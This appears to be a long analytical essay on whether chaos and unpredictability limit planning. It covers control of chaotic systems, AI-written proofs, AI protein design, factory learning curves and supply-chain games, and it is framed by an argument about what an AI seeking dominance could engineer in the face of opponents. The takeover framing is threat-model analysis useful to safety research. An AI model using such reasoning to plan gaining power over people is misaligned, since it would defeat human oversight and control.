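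Controlling a chaotic system takes less information when the goal is looser. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, studies how much information is needed to keep a chaotic system inside a region without holding it to a particular path. Roughly, the controller only has to counter the instability that would carry the system out of the region. If the region contains an attractor, a set of states that the system settles into by itself, no information is needed. For example, the atmosphere stays within the range of ordinary weather without any control.

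### When long forecasts lose their value

*Prediction* (Millner and Heyen 2018, published in an economics journal in 2021) examines how valuable long-range forecasts are to someone who can keep adjusting. In the model, a decision-maker chooses a level of activity each period, such as a firm's output, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best level. Changing the level also causes a loss, which is greater for one large change than for several small ones, so it helps to prepare early. Each period, the decision-maker receives new forecasts of all future periods.

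The best choice is a weighted average of the present level and the expected best levels in all later periods. The weights shrink by a constant proportion each period. Suppose a change causes three times as much loss as a mismatch of the same size, a ratio Millner and Heyen consider fairly high, and the decision-maker discounts the future by about 5% per period. By their formula, the expected best level ten periods ahead then gets about 0.2% as much weight as the current one.

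They also imagine giving the decision-maker a fixed amount of forecasting accuracy to divide between near and distant periods. The decision-maker puts most of it into the next few periods and very little into anything more than ten periods away. This holds even when adjustment is very costly and the distant future is much more uncertain than the near one. Accurate short-range forecasts make up for errors in the long-range ones as events get closer.

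This result depends on being able to adjust. The American Economic Association's summary *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) contrasts this with the position of farmers, who need the long forecast because they can't change their crops if the weather turns out badly two months after planting.

Millner and Heyen also assume that decisions don't affect the environment and that a given mistake does the same harm in any circumstances. They consider the model suitable for a town adapting to climate change, but less so for large actors whose choices change what they are trying to predict. An AI seeking dominance would be such an actor, because people would respond to what it did. Some of its mistakes might also be irreversible. The model is therefore good evidence that long plans can work without long forecasts, but it only weakly supports this for plans that somebody is trying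 to stop.

### Steering simulated weather

Weather is the standard example of chaos, so attempts to control it are a useful test. In Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1981, aircraft seeded hurricanes with silver iodide to weaken them, but researchers never confirmed a robust effect. Recent work uses simulations to try to exploit the chaos.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, used Lorenz's 1963 convection model, whose state moves around two regions shaped like a butterfly's wings and switches between them irregularly. Small pushes were enough to keep the state on one wing. In experiments of this type, the controller has to estimate the true state of the simulated world from imperfect observations, as a real forecaster would. Ouyang and Kotsuki (2023) then looked for ways to use fewer and smaller pushes.

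Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, moved from this toy model to a simulated tropical cyclone. Every hour for 72 hours, their controller ran 100 one-hour forecasts and compared them to calculate where removing water vapour near the sea surface would weaken the storm. Higher pressure at a storm's centre means a weaker storm, and the modest goal was to raise it from about 955 to 960 hectopascals.

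The researchers tried six versions, each confining the intervention to a smaller area than the last. All but the most restricted version weakened the storm and reduced its maximum wind speed. The most effective places to intervene were about 250 km from the centre. Earlier proposals would have required cooling around 100,000 km² of ocean, but Sawada and colleagues estimate that each hourly intervention could cover less than 1,000 km² if its location kept moving.

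The conditions favoured the controller, which received measurements of wind, temperature and humidity every 10 km, every hour, and made its forecasts with the same model that generated the storm. The experiment covered only one storm, in idealized surroundings, so it gives no success rate. The interventions were equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50%, far larger than the tiny disturbances described by the butterfly effect. Sawada and colleagues don't claim to have a practical method, and they say that moving the intervention every hour would be difficult.

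A more basic problem is that storms have no walls. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, asks how long a controller can hold one region of a chaotic system near a desired path while leaving the rest alone. If the controls are strong, the answer is approximately

T ≈ (1/λ) · ln[ (γ + λ) · e_in / (b · e_out) ]

where λ is the rate at which errors grow outside the region, γ is the rate at which the controller removes them inside, and b measures how strongly the outside affects the inside. The terms e_in and e_out are the initial distances from the desired path inside and outside the region.

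This is the same kind of logarithm that limits prediction, so making the controls ten times as effective adds at most about 2.3/λ to the time. In Sawada's simulations, controls spread across the whole system could keep it on the desired path if they were dense and strong enough. The same controls confined to one small square worked only briefly before errors flowed in from outside. An engineer can reduce b by enclosing the system, as with a plasma in a vessel, but this isn't possible with a hurricane.

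*Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land* (Lapointe, 2026) describes a proposal to divert storms like Hurricane Sandy with small amounts of carefully timed cloud seeding, and the many obstacles to it. *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026) describes a model that may predict weather well past the usual two-week limit. Longer forecasts would help someone decide where to intervene, but the cyclone experiment needed only one-hour forecasts and lacked a way to dry out the air over a thousand square kilometres of sea.

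### Where a small push is enough

Gwern also argues that sensitivity is "conserved", meaning that if a system is extremely sensitive where it crosses from one pattern of behaviour to another, it must be extremely insensitive elsewhere. If he is right, control would be much easier, because a controller could reserve its interventions for the crossings.

Some chaotic systems are sensitive mainly in certain regions. In Lorenz's model, a small push matters most near the place where the attractor's two wings meet. Other systems are sensitive everywhere. The doubling map, one of the simplest chaotic systems, doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. The gap between two nearby numbers doubles at every step, wherever they are, so there is no region where a controller could stop making corrections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia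 of Philosophy, strong definitions of chaos require nearby paths to separate exponentially, on average, from almost every starting point.

The mistake doesn't invalidate Gwern's main argument, because feedback can control the doubling map too. By the data-rate theorem, this requires just over one bit of feedback per step, but the controller has to keep running.

Gwern also reasons that if the flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, another flap could prevent one. This may be true, but finding the right flap requires prediction. Chaos amplifies a push and a measurement error at the same rate. If a controller knows the ball's position to within 1 mm and pushes it by 0.01 mm, the push will eventually change where the ball goes, but the controller can't tell whether for better or worse. To be useful, a single push generally has to be at least about as large as the uncertainty about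 the state. Control replaces long forecasts with short ones, but the controller still has to predict the effect of its push up to the next measurement.

### Four conditions for control

Gwern's reply succeeds wherever someone can keep measuring and correcting, and how far that is possible varies from one domain to another. Strength in one respect can partly make up for weakness in another, so these are matters of degree. For any domain that seems too chaotic to plan in, there are four things to check:

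1. Fast sensing. Can the controller measure the things that matter before errors in them grow too large? An annual survey is little use against an error that doubles every month, because between surveys it grows about four-thousandfold.
2. An adequate actuator. Can the controller push hard enough, in the right place? Suppose a magnet can move the pinball by up to 4 mm between bounces. Even with perfect sensing, it can hold errors of up to 1 mm, since a bounce turns 1 mm into 5 mm and the magnet takes back 4. Larger errors escape.
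3. Short delay. How much does an error grow between the measurement and the correction? Over three bounces, an error of 0.1 mm becomes 12.5 mm, which is too much for the same magnet.
4. No opponent correcting the other way. Is anyone able and willing to undo the corrections? If a rival's magnet can push the ball 3 mm in the wrong direction at each bounce, the largest error that the first magnet can hold falls from 1 mm to 0.25 mm. If the magnets are equally strong, it falls to zero. A rival can also blind the sensors, or act at random so that even short forecasts fail.

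## Designing software and molecules

Feedback lets people succeed in systems they can't predict far ahead. Designers can also choose to build something predictable. The engineering argument relies on this freedom for its premise that design, manufacture and deployment are predictable enough to plan and test. Making things in quantity adds other problems, but much of the work in software and chemistry is design.

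### Choosing predictable designs

A weather forecaster has to take the atmosphere as it is, but an engineer building a bridge needs only one design that stands up and can ignore the countless structures that nobody could analyse. The engineer can also make the beams stronger than the calculations require, in case the calculations are slightly wrong, and test each part before assembly.

This freedom helps even when the machine can behave chaotically. A trebuchet is a medieval siege engine in which a falling weight swings a long arm, and a sling at the end of the arm hurls the missile. The arm and sling move much like a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos. *Applications of Chaos* reports a rule of thumb from the trebuchet enthusiast Hastings Greer that a design won't win competitions if simulating it means following a double pendulum through many doublings of the error.

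Suppose a builder can set the starting position to within one part in a thousand. After three doublings the error is still below 1%, but after ten it is about 100%. Greer once designed trebuchets with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best. The algorithm produced a very efficient machine that depended on precise timing after several swings, so Greer knew nobody could build it. An ordinary trebuchet obeys the same equations but releases its missile before small errors have grown much.

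Avoiding chaos can therefore mean giving up designs that look better on paper. A superhuman designer could also improve trebuchets only a little, because hobbyists settled the basic design 15 to 20 years ago and only details of construction remain. Software and molecules have vastly more possible designs.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for proposing machines that build things atom by atom, used the same freedom to reason about technologies that nobody can make yet. Nesov explains in *Exploratory Engineering* that exploratory engineering leads to an understanding of what future manufacturing could produce, rather than to a product as ordinary design does. Since nobody has to build or sell the result, the engineer can choose generous safety margins over good performance.

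*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives Drexler's example of a tiny mechanical system with five essential parts: a motor, a power supply, a vacuum pump, a pressure sensor and a gas-tight wall. There are ten plausible ways to make each part. Suppose each way has an even chance of working, independently of the others. Any particular combination of five then has only a 1 in 32 chance of success. But the chance that all ten versions of one part fail is 1 in 1,024, so the chance that every part has at least one working version is

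(1 − 1/1,024)⁵ ≈ 99.5%

Finding the working versions takes at most 50 tests if engineers can test the parts separately. Testing complete systems could take up to 100,000.

The calculation assumes that the motors fail independently. If there is a one-in-five chance that all ten share the same fatal mistake, the overall probability of success drops to about 80%. Parts that work alone can also interfere with each other when connected. Even a sound exploratory design shows only that a device is possible, and an AI competing with rivals would also need to know how to build it and how long that would take.

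Some designers use chaos deliberately. Liquids flowing through hair-thin channels hardly mix, so engineers cut ridges into the channel floor to stretch and fold the streams. Cloudflare, an internet company, films a wall of lava lamps and uses the images to help generate unpredictable encryption keys. In both cases the designer relies on the statistics of the motion and doesn't need to know its path.

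### Why software is predictable

Digital circuits remove small errors at every step, whereas each bounce in pinball multiplies an error by at least five. Suppose a chip represents 0 by 0 volts and 1 by 1 volt, and each logic gate treats anything below 0.3 volts as a 0 and anything above 0.7 as a 1. If noise raises a 0 to 0.1 volts, the next gate still treats it as a 0 and sends out a signal with almost none of that error. Small errors therefore don't build up, even when a computer carries out billions of steps in a row.

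Programs can be extremely sensitive to their inputs. A program can simulate Lorenz's chaotic model of convection, and changing one bit of the input to a cryptographic hash function changes about half the bits of the output. But most programs do the same thing every time they start from the same state with the same input, so programmers can reproduce a failure, find its cause and fix it. This is harder when several parts of a program run at once, because the result may depend on tiny differences in timing.

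Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Formal verification goes further, by proving mathematically that a program has some property for every input. Take a loop that copies a message into a block of memory with room for 100 bytes. If it wrote a 101st byte, it would overwrite something else, and attackers can often exploit that. To rule this out, a proof establishes two facts:

1. Before the loop starts, it has copied no more than 100 bytes.
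2. If it has copied no more than 100 bytes before any given pass, the same is true after that pass.

Together these cover messages of every length, including ones that nobody has thought of.

### Proofs written by AI

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company.

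The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed random inputs to a library to see whether it crashes. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), software converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing them all would be hopeless. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes.

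According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers only 239 specific ways of calling the libraries, on a mathematical model of one type of chip and of the Linux operating system. A program that uses a library in some other way could still crash it. For most of these libraries, the guarantee does not cover whether the answers are right, although Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, follows its published standard.

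Other groups have proved more ambitious properties. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to verify the reference software for the encrypted messaging service Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof showing, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the machine code that runs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a complete Linux program on the most common type of computer processor. Proofs about machine code remove the need to trust the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code.

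A long proof can be as fragile as a long chain of forecasts if nobody checks its steps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude spent 11 days writing a computer-checked proof of the theorem, with 29,500 intermediate results. If each result had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be less than one in a trillion. But Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every step. When the program rejects a faulty step, the AI can try again. This is closed-loop control applied to reasoning, and it works because checking is fast, takes little computing power and is almost never wrong.

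### From a correct program to an effect in the world

Someone still has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof covers only its specification and its model of the machine. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the Signal project supports their point. Its 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of definitions that people have to trust. If those definitions leave out something that matters, a checker will still accept the proof. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification becomes the bottleneck.

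Verified code also has no effect until people install it, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists organizational inertia among the barriers. Similarly, finding flaws with AI doesn't make software safer until someone fixes them. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those that the model had rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved such a rating. But the news site Help Net Security reports that the maintainers who have to fix the flaws, many of them volunteers, have become a major bottleneck.

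Finding a flaw is also little help in predicting whether anyone will attack it. Attackers are known to exploit only a small percentage of recorded flaws. To use one, an attacker has to find a worthwhile target that runs the software and hasn't installed a fix.

Even a small percentage of recorded flaws being exploited can mean many attacks. If AI doubled the number of recorded flaws and that percentage stayed the same, attackers would exploit twice as many. The effect of software also depends on what its users, maintainers and opponents do, which cannot be proved from the code.

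### Three obstacles to designing molecules

When people say that chemistry is too complex to predict, they may mean that it is chaotic, that the calculation takes too long, or that nobody has measured a relevant fact.

Molecules certainly move chaotically. The atoms in a liquid collide constantly, and errors in their positions grow enormously within a tiny fraction of a second, so no computer could predict where each atom of a dissolved drug will be a minute from now. Drug designers don't need to know. They care about how much of the time the drug stays attached to its target in the body, which is a matter of statistics. If there is far more drug than target, the fraction of targets that the drug occupies is

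C / (C + K)

Here C is the concentration of the drug and K is its dissociation constant, the concentration at which the drug occupies half its targets. If K is 10 units, a concentration of 90 units occupies 90% of the targets, regardless of how individual atoms move.

Small accidents do sometimes matter. In 1998 the drug company Abbott had to withdraw capsules of ritonavir, an HIV medicine, because a previously unknown crystal form had appeared that dissolved less well. A crystal starts when a few molecules happen to line up, and a single seed crystal can convert a whole batch to its form. Abbott was able to correct even this problem by changing the formulation.

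The amount of computation needed is a different problem. Physicists have known the basic equation for electrons in matter since 1926, but they can't solve it exactly for most materials. Storing the full quantum state of N electrons on a grid with ten points in each direction takes 10³ᴺ numbers. The smallest repeating unit of table salt has 28 electrons and would need 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

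Researchers use approximations instead. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the overall density of the electrons rather than all their possible arrangements. Its computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system ten times as large takes a thousand times as long. Simple versions can be wrong by a factor of two about the band gap, the property that sets the colour of an LED. A more accurate method, GW, takes about ten thousand times as long when the system is ten times as large, and can still be wrong by around 10% for some simple crystals.

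The exact calculation resembles forecasting a chaotic system in that the returns on effort are logarithmic. A computer with a thousand times as much memory could handle only one more electron. But approximations can avoid this problem, because the equation already determines the answer and the difficulty is in computing it. Better algorithms can reduce that difficulty, and quantum computers may too. Neither would help much with predicting the path of a pinball, because the missing information is the ball's exact position.

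Even a rough calculation can be very useful to someone who can choose among designs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate materials have the right properties, and a quick simulation keeps 80% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones. That leaves 107 candidates, 8 of them good. Laboratory workers would then have to test about 13 candidates for each success, instead of about 100.

When the equations don't contain the necessary information, researchers still have to gather it by experiment. A perfect calculation for pure silicon wouldn't give the properties of a particular lump unless somebody had measured its impurities. Similarly, knowing that a drug sticks to its target doesn't reveal everything else it will do in a patient.

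### Success rates in the laboratory

Much recent work on AI-designed molecules concerns binders, which are proteins or smaller molecules that attach to a chosen target. Many medicines work this way. Traditional searches screen millions of candidates, few of which succeed. *Latent-X* (2025) describes a specialized AI model whose designers tested as few as 30 to 100 candidates per target. For each benchmark target, more than 90% of the small ring-shaped molecules they tested attached to it.

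General-purpose AI can now run such a project with little help. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), researchers gave two Claude models long written instructions, existing design software and up to 12,500 hours of computing on specialized chips. The models chose where the proteins should attach to each target, generated candidates and selected the most promising, without further scientific guidance. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. The hit rate was between 22 and 35%, depending on the model and on whether it worked on one target at a time, compared with 10 to 15% for a typical project.

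The averages combine very different success rates for different targets. If every design had an independent 27% chance of binding, the chance that 30 designs for a target would all fail would be less than one in 10,000. Yet none of 90 designs bound reliably to maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth, flexible surface that gives a binder little to hold. Failures cluster by target, so making more designs of the same kind may not help. A designer who can choose among several targets is much more likely to succeed than one who must hit a particular target.

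The less capable of the two Claude models succeeded against TNFα, an inflammation-related protein that several expert groups had struggled with, while the more capable one failed. Anthropic doesn't know why. The result shows that a model's general ability is an imperfect guide to its success on a given molecule, but it isn't evidence of chaos.

Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, objects that Claude hadn't learned new protein physics. It was operating specialist models that protein designers already use, and Horsman says the laboratory tests probably cost over $100,000. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, but it hardly affects the engineering argument, which requires an AI to get designs to work, not to invent all its own tools. The cost of the tests matters more, because it shows that the AI still depended on laboratories and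 money.

Success rates are lower on harder problems. In Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026), an early step towards better antivenoms, laboratories tested 211 designs against five toxins. Seventeen designs (8%) attached to a toxin, covering four of the five. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026) notes that nobody has shown any of them neutralizes venom. A useful medicine would also have to be safe, reach the right part of the body and last long enough to work.

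Automation can speed up testing as well as design if the measurements are reliable. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, using software that chose recipes and learned from failures. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in 2024 and concluded that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials, in part because its software had misinterpreted X-ray measurements. An automated laboratory uses its measurements to choose its next experiments, so faulty measurements can lead it to make the wrong adjustments.

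Interpretation has improved since then. A newer Claude model used the raw files from a chemical sample to calculate the sample's purity as 96.4%, close to the laboratory's 96.33%. It first reported that four signals had disappeared in a follow-up measurement, then checked its work and found that only two had. The model's two analyses took 23 and 19 minutes, while the laboratory's finished report had taken four days. An error rate can't be estimated from this one routine sample.

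Making and testing new proteins still takes weeks, which limits how much a faster designer can gain. If design takes eight weeks and testing takes three, an AI that finishes the design in two days makes design 28 times as fast, but it shortens the whole cycle only from 77 days to 23, which is a little over three times as fast. More laboratories could test more candidates at once, but they wouldn't shorten each round. A molecule that needs ten rounds of improvement, each building on the results of the last, would still take more than seven months.

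## Building factories and deploying hardware

A working design has little effect until somebody makes it in quantity, delivers it and keeps it running. The engineering argument depends on these steps being predictable too. Factory engineers have much the same freedom as designers, since they can choose a layout that is easy to control. But a factory also needs materials, electricity, workers and permission to build, and many of these come from people the owner doesn't control.

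### Catching errors on the production line

A machine that makes the same part thousands of times never makes two exactly alike. Statistical process control, which the physicist Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, helps operators tell ordinary variation from a fault.

Suppose a lathe cuts shafts 10 mm wide, with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm, and an inspector averages the widths of four shafts every hour. While the lathe works normally, 99.7% of these averages fall between 9.985 and 10.015 mm. If the cutting tool wears down and the shafts become 0.02 mm too wide, each hourly average has about an 84% chance of falling outside this range. When one does, the operator resets the machine.

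This is closed-loop control under easy conditions. An error in one shaft doesn't affect the next, so errors don't multiply as they do in pinball. But the method catches only the faults that inspectors measure.

### Learning curves and Liberty ships

The cost of a product often falls fairly regularly as its makers produce more of it. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) gives the usual formula, known as Wright's curve:

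Y = aXᵇ

Here Y is the cost per unit, a is the cost of the first unit, X is the number made so far, and b is a negative number. Each doubling of X cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2ᵇ. If that fraction is 20% and the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51.

A famous example is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship that 16 American shipyards built during the Second World War. They delivered 2,580 of them, by far the longest production run of any ship design. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, gives these figures for the four largest yards:

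| Yard | Liberty ships built | Days for first ship | Days for last ship | Labour hours for first ship | Labour hours for last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 336 | 273 | 48 | 1,735,000 | 475,000 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 351 | 159 | 27 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 284 | 244 | 40 | 1,199,000 | 465,000 |
| Oregon | 330 | 253 | 25 | 1,058,000 | 530,000 |

Between Calship's first and last ships, the labour needed per ship fell by an average of about 14% with each doubling of output. An earlier study of individual yards had found reductions of 12 to 24%.

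Economists long attributed the productivity gain in building Liberty ships to learning by doing, but Thompson found other causes at the Calship yard. The yard built its first ships while it was still under construction. Only a third of its total investment went into the original facilities, and later spending on cranes, welding equipment and prefabrication accounts for most of the gain. Quality also fell as poor supervision and bonuses for fast work led to bad welds, and more than a tenth of all Liberty ships developed fractures, some disastrous. After accounting for these factors, Thompson found almost no productivity gain left to attribute to learning.

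In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) look beyond the single Calship yard to a much larger collection of data on wartime products. They attribute the fall in costs about equally to growing experience and to technical progress that didn't depend on it. The researchers agree that costs fell a long way but disagree about why. A planner can therefore expect volume production to get cheaper, but may have to pay for new equipment to make that happen, and shouldn't judge a factory by output alone.

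Large-scale production can affect the outcome of a war. According to *Engines of Power* (2021), American industry made more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined, and historians give Allied mass production much of the credit for victory.

### Forecasting a war economy

Early in 1942, American military leaders wanted to equip enough troops to invade Europe in 1943. The Hoover Institution's book review *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men* describes how the economist Simon Kuznets compared the plan's requirements with the likely supply of raw materials, machine tools and labour, and concluded that the country could not meet them. Some machine tools the plan required in 1942 would take more than two years to make.

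Kuznets and his colleague Robert Nathan recommended spreading the 1942 goals over two years, which meant delaying the invasion until at least 1944. The army's head of supply wanted their report hidden, but they won the argument, and the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944. The government changed its plans in response to the forecast, so this isn't a clean test of it. Still, Kuznets needed only totals to identify the main constraints, and didn't have to predict any battles.

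Allocating materials to particular factories was harder. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes a system in which officials rated contracts by importance and manufacturers had to complete the top-rated ones first. No official wanted the blame for a delay, so they gave more and more contracts the top rating, until it was only a "hunting license" for materials. The government added higher ratings, and the same thing happened. The system failed because people responded to its rules, which is closer to strategic unpredictability than to chaos.

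In 1943 the US government introduced the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed only steel, copper and aluminium and left more decisions to the armed services and their contractors. Many historians credit it with the growth in munitions production from about $30 billion in 1942 to nearly $60 billion in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff disagree, because the plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when the government was already beginning to cut back munitions production. They suggest that production may have fallen short earlier just because building things takes time. An AI might have allocated steel better than wartime officials, but it would still have had to wait for the new plants.

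### Chaos inside a factory

Simple models of factories can be chaotic in the strict sense. Chase, Serrano and Ramadge (1993), in *Periodicity and chaos from switched flow systems*, analysed a machine that switches between queues. For example, a pipe might fill three tanks, one at a time. Each tank drains into a machine at 1 litre a minute, and the pipe delivers 3 litres a minute. Whenever a tank runs dry, the pipe switches to it.

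Suppose tank A has just run dry, B holds 30 litres and C holds 70. A now gains 2 litres a minute while the others each lose 1. After 30 minutes B is empty, A holds 60 litres and C holds 40.

If B had started with 31 litres and C with 69, B would have run dry after 31 minutes, leaving 62 litres in A and 38 in C. The difference of 1 litre has become 2. It grows to 4 at the next switch and 8 at the one after, so nobody can predict far ahead when the pipe will switch or how full each tank will be. The machines still process exactly 3 litres a minute between them, so a manager who cares only about output can ignore the chaos.

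*Deterministic Chaos in a Model of Discrete Manufacturing* (Bartholdi, Eisenstein and Lim, 2009) found chaos in a more realistic model. In a "bucket brigade", each worker carries an item along the line until a colleague further down takes it over, then walks back for another. Suppose two workers move forward at the same speed, but one walks back three times as fast as the other. If the faster walker starts the line, the workers soon hand over every item at the same point. If they swap places, any small difference in where they hand over an item doubles at the next handover, and finished products come off the line at irregular times.

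Average output is the same in both cases, but the irregularity means the company needs more spare stock, has more trouble coordinating with suppliers and customers, and has to train both workers in every part of the job. The workers can remove the irregularity at no expense by swapping back.

Bartholdi and colleagues believed this was the first proven case of chaos in a factory that makes separate items. An earlier survey had found none in realistic models. *Periodic orbits in a class of re-entrant manufacturing systems* (2000) proves that one family of factory models always settles into repeating cycles. Chaos in factories therefore seems uncommon, and sometimes easy to remove.

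### The beer distribution game

Supply chains are less stable, because orders take time to arrive and each company sees only part of the chain. Business schools teach this with the beer distribution game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the factory decides how much beer to brew, and the others decide how much to order from the next player up the chain. Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case of unfilled orders costs $1.

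*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987) analysed 11 games whose 44 players ranged from undergraduates to senior executives. Customer demand changed only once, from 4 cases a week to 8, but orders at the factory, the top of the supply chain, peaked at 32 cases on average. Teams spent about ten times as much as they would have with a simple ordering rule, and most players blamed outside events for swings they had caused themselves.

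Their main mistake was to forget about beer that was already on its way. Sterman describes their decisions with a formula:

order = expected demand + α · (target − stock − β · goods on order)

Here α is how strongly a player reacts to a shortage, and β is the fraction of outstanding orders the player takes into account.

To see why β matters, take a shop that starts with 12 cases and receives each order three weeks after placing it. In week 1, demand rises from 4 cases a week to 8 and stays there. The shopkeeper expects the new demand to last and tries to correct any shortage at once, so α is 1. The weekly orders are:

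| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring goods on order (β = 0) | 12 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 24 |
| Counting goods on order (β = 1) | 20 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With the better rule, the shop places one large order to fill the gap and then orders exactly what it sells, whereas the worse rule makes it alternate between panic ordering and excess stock.

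*Deterministic Chaos in the Beer Production-Distribution Model* (Mosekilde and Larsen, 1988) showed that large swings can be chaotic. In simulations by Mosekilde, Larsen and Sterman, ordering rules of the kind people used could produce steady cycles, chaos or other patterns, and a slight change in a rule could switch the supply chain from one pattern to another. The mechanism resembles the stretching and folding in other chaotic systems. Overreaction makes small differences grow, but orders and stocks can't fall below zero, which keeps the swings from growing without limit. *Nonlinear dynamic phenomena in the beer model*, by Mosekilde and Laugesen, traces the model's complicated behaviour to these lower limits.

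The evidence for chaos comes from the simulations. Sterman's games lasted about 36 weeks and a typical swing took 21 weeks, so the games were too short to show chaos.

Counting goods on order costs almost nothing. Sharing information helps too. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an experiment in which players who could see one another's stocks had smaller swings, though the swings didn't disappear. Dogan and Sterman found swings even when demand never changed and every player knew it wouldn't. Extra stock absorbs mistakes, but an additional 12 cases for each of the four players would cost $24 a week at the game's rates, or $864 over 36 weeks.

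### AI in charge of the orders

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave the players' jobs to several AI models and compared them with more than 100 students. The best arrangement cut costs by up to 80%.

The models' results varied a lot between games. Over 30 games with identical demand, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927 and its worst was 8,644. Small differences between runs grew over time and further up the chain. Taking a majority vote among 100 answers for each order didn't help, which suggests the model was using a poor ordering rule rather than making random slips. Capping each player's budget to prevent panic buying did help, cutting GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%, and telling all the players the current customer demand cut them by 18%.

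*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three newer small models in a similar four-company chain. In two games with the same model, instructions and customer demand, the supplier's orders varied 8 times as much as demand in one game and 134 times as much in the other. The difference came only from randomness in the model's answers, which the chain amplified.

Customers received at least 94% of what they had ordered in every game, but most of the AI-run chains made less money than chains run by simple scripts. One script, which just passed on each order it received, added almost no variation except when a fire stopped the supplier's production. The AIs were small models using little reasoning, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest systems could do. An AI that understood the problem could also leave the ordering to a script.

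### Why large projects run late

Most delays aren't caused by chaos. Suppose a factory can't open until 20 permits and deliveries have arrived, and each independently has a 95% chance of being on time. The chance that all 20 are on time is 36%. But the delay doesn't grow exponentially. If the last of them arrives six weeks late, the factory opens about six weeks late.

Overruns also depend on what people are building. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) reports average cost overruns of 120% for nuclear power stations but only 1% for solar power. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so builders can correct a mistake on the first row before they install the rest, while a nuclear station has many unusual parts that all have to work together. A planner who can choose the design can avoid much of the risk by building in small, repeated units.

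Permits and scarce inputs remain constraints. The AI company xAI says it took 122 days to build its first large data centre, in Memphis, in 2024. The local grid couldn't supply enough power in time, so the company brought in gas turbines, and by 2025 it was in a dispute with residents and campaigners over permits for them. The building work was fast and fairly predictable, but the power supply depended on a utility, regulators and neighbours.

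### Robots and drones in use

Machines wear out and break, but usually at predictable average rates. In 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW factory in about 1,250 hours of operation. The robots' forearms failed most often, and Figure redesigned them for the next model.

Individual reliability matters more when machines depend on one another. If a production line has 20 robots in a row, each available 99% of the time, and any stoppage halts the line, it runs only 82% of the time. Storing half-finished goods between the robots lets the others keep working while one is repaired. With enough storage, the line could run nearly 99% of the time, but the stored goods take up space and cost money.

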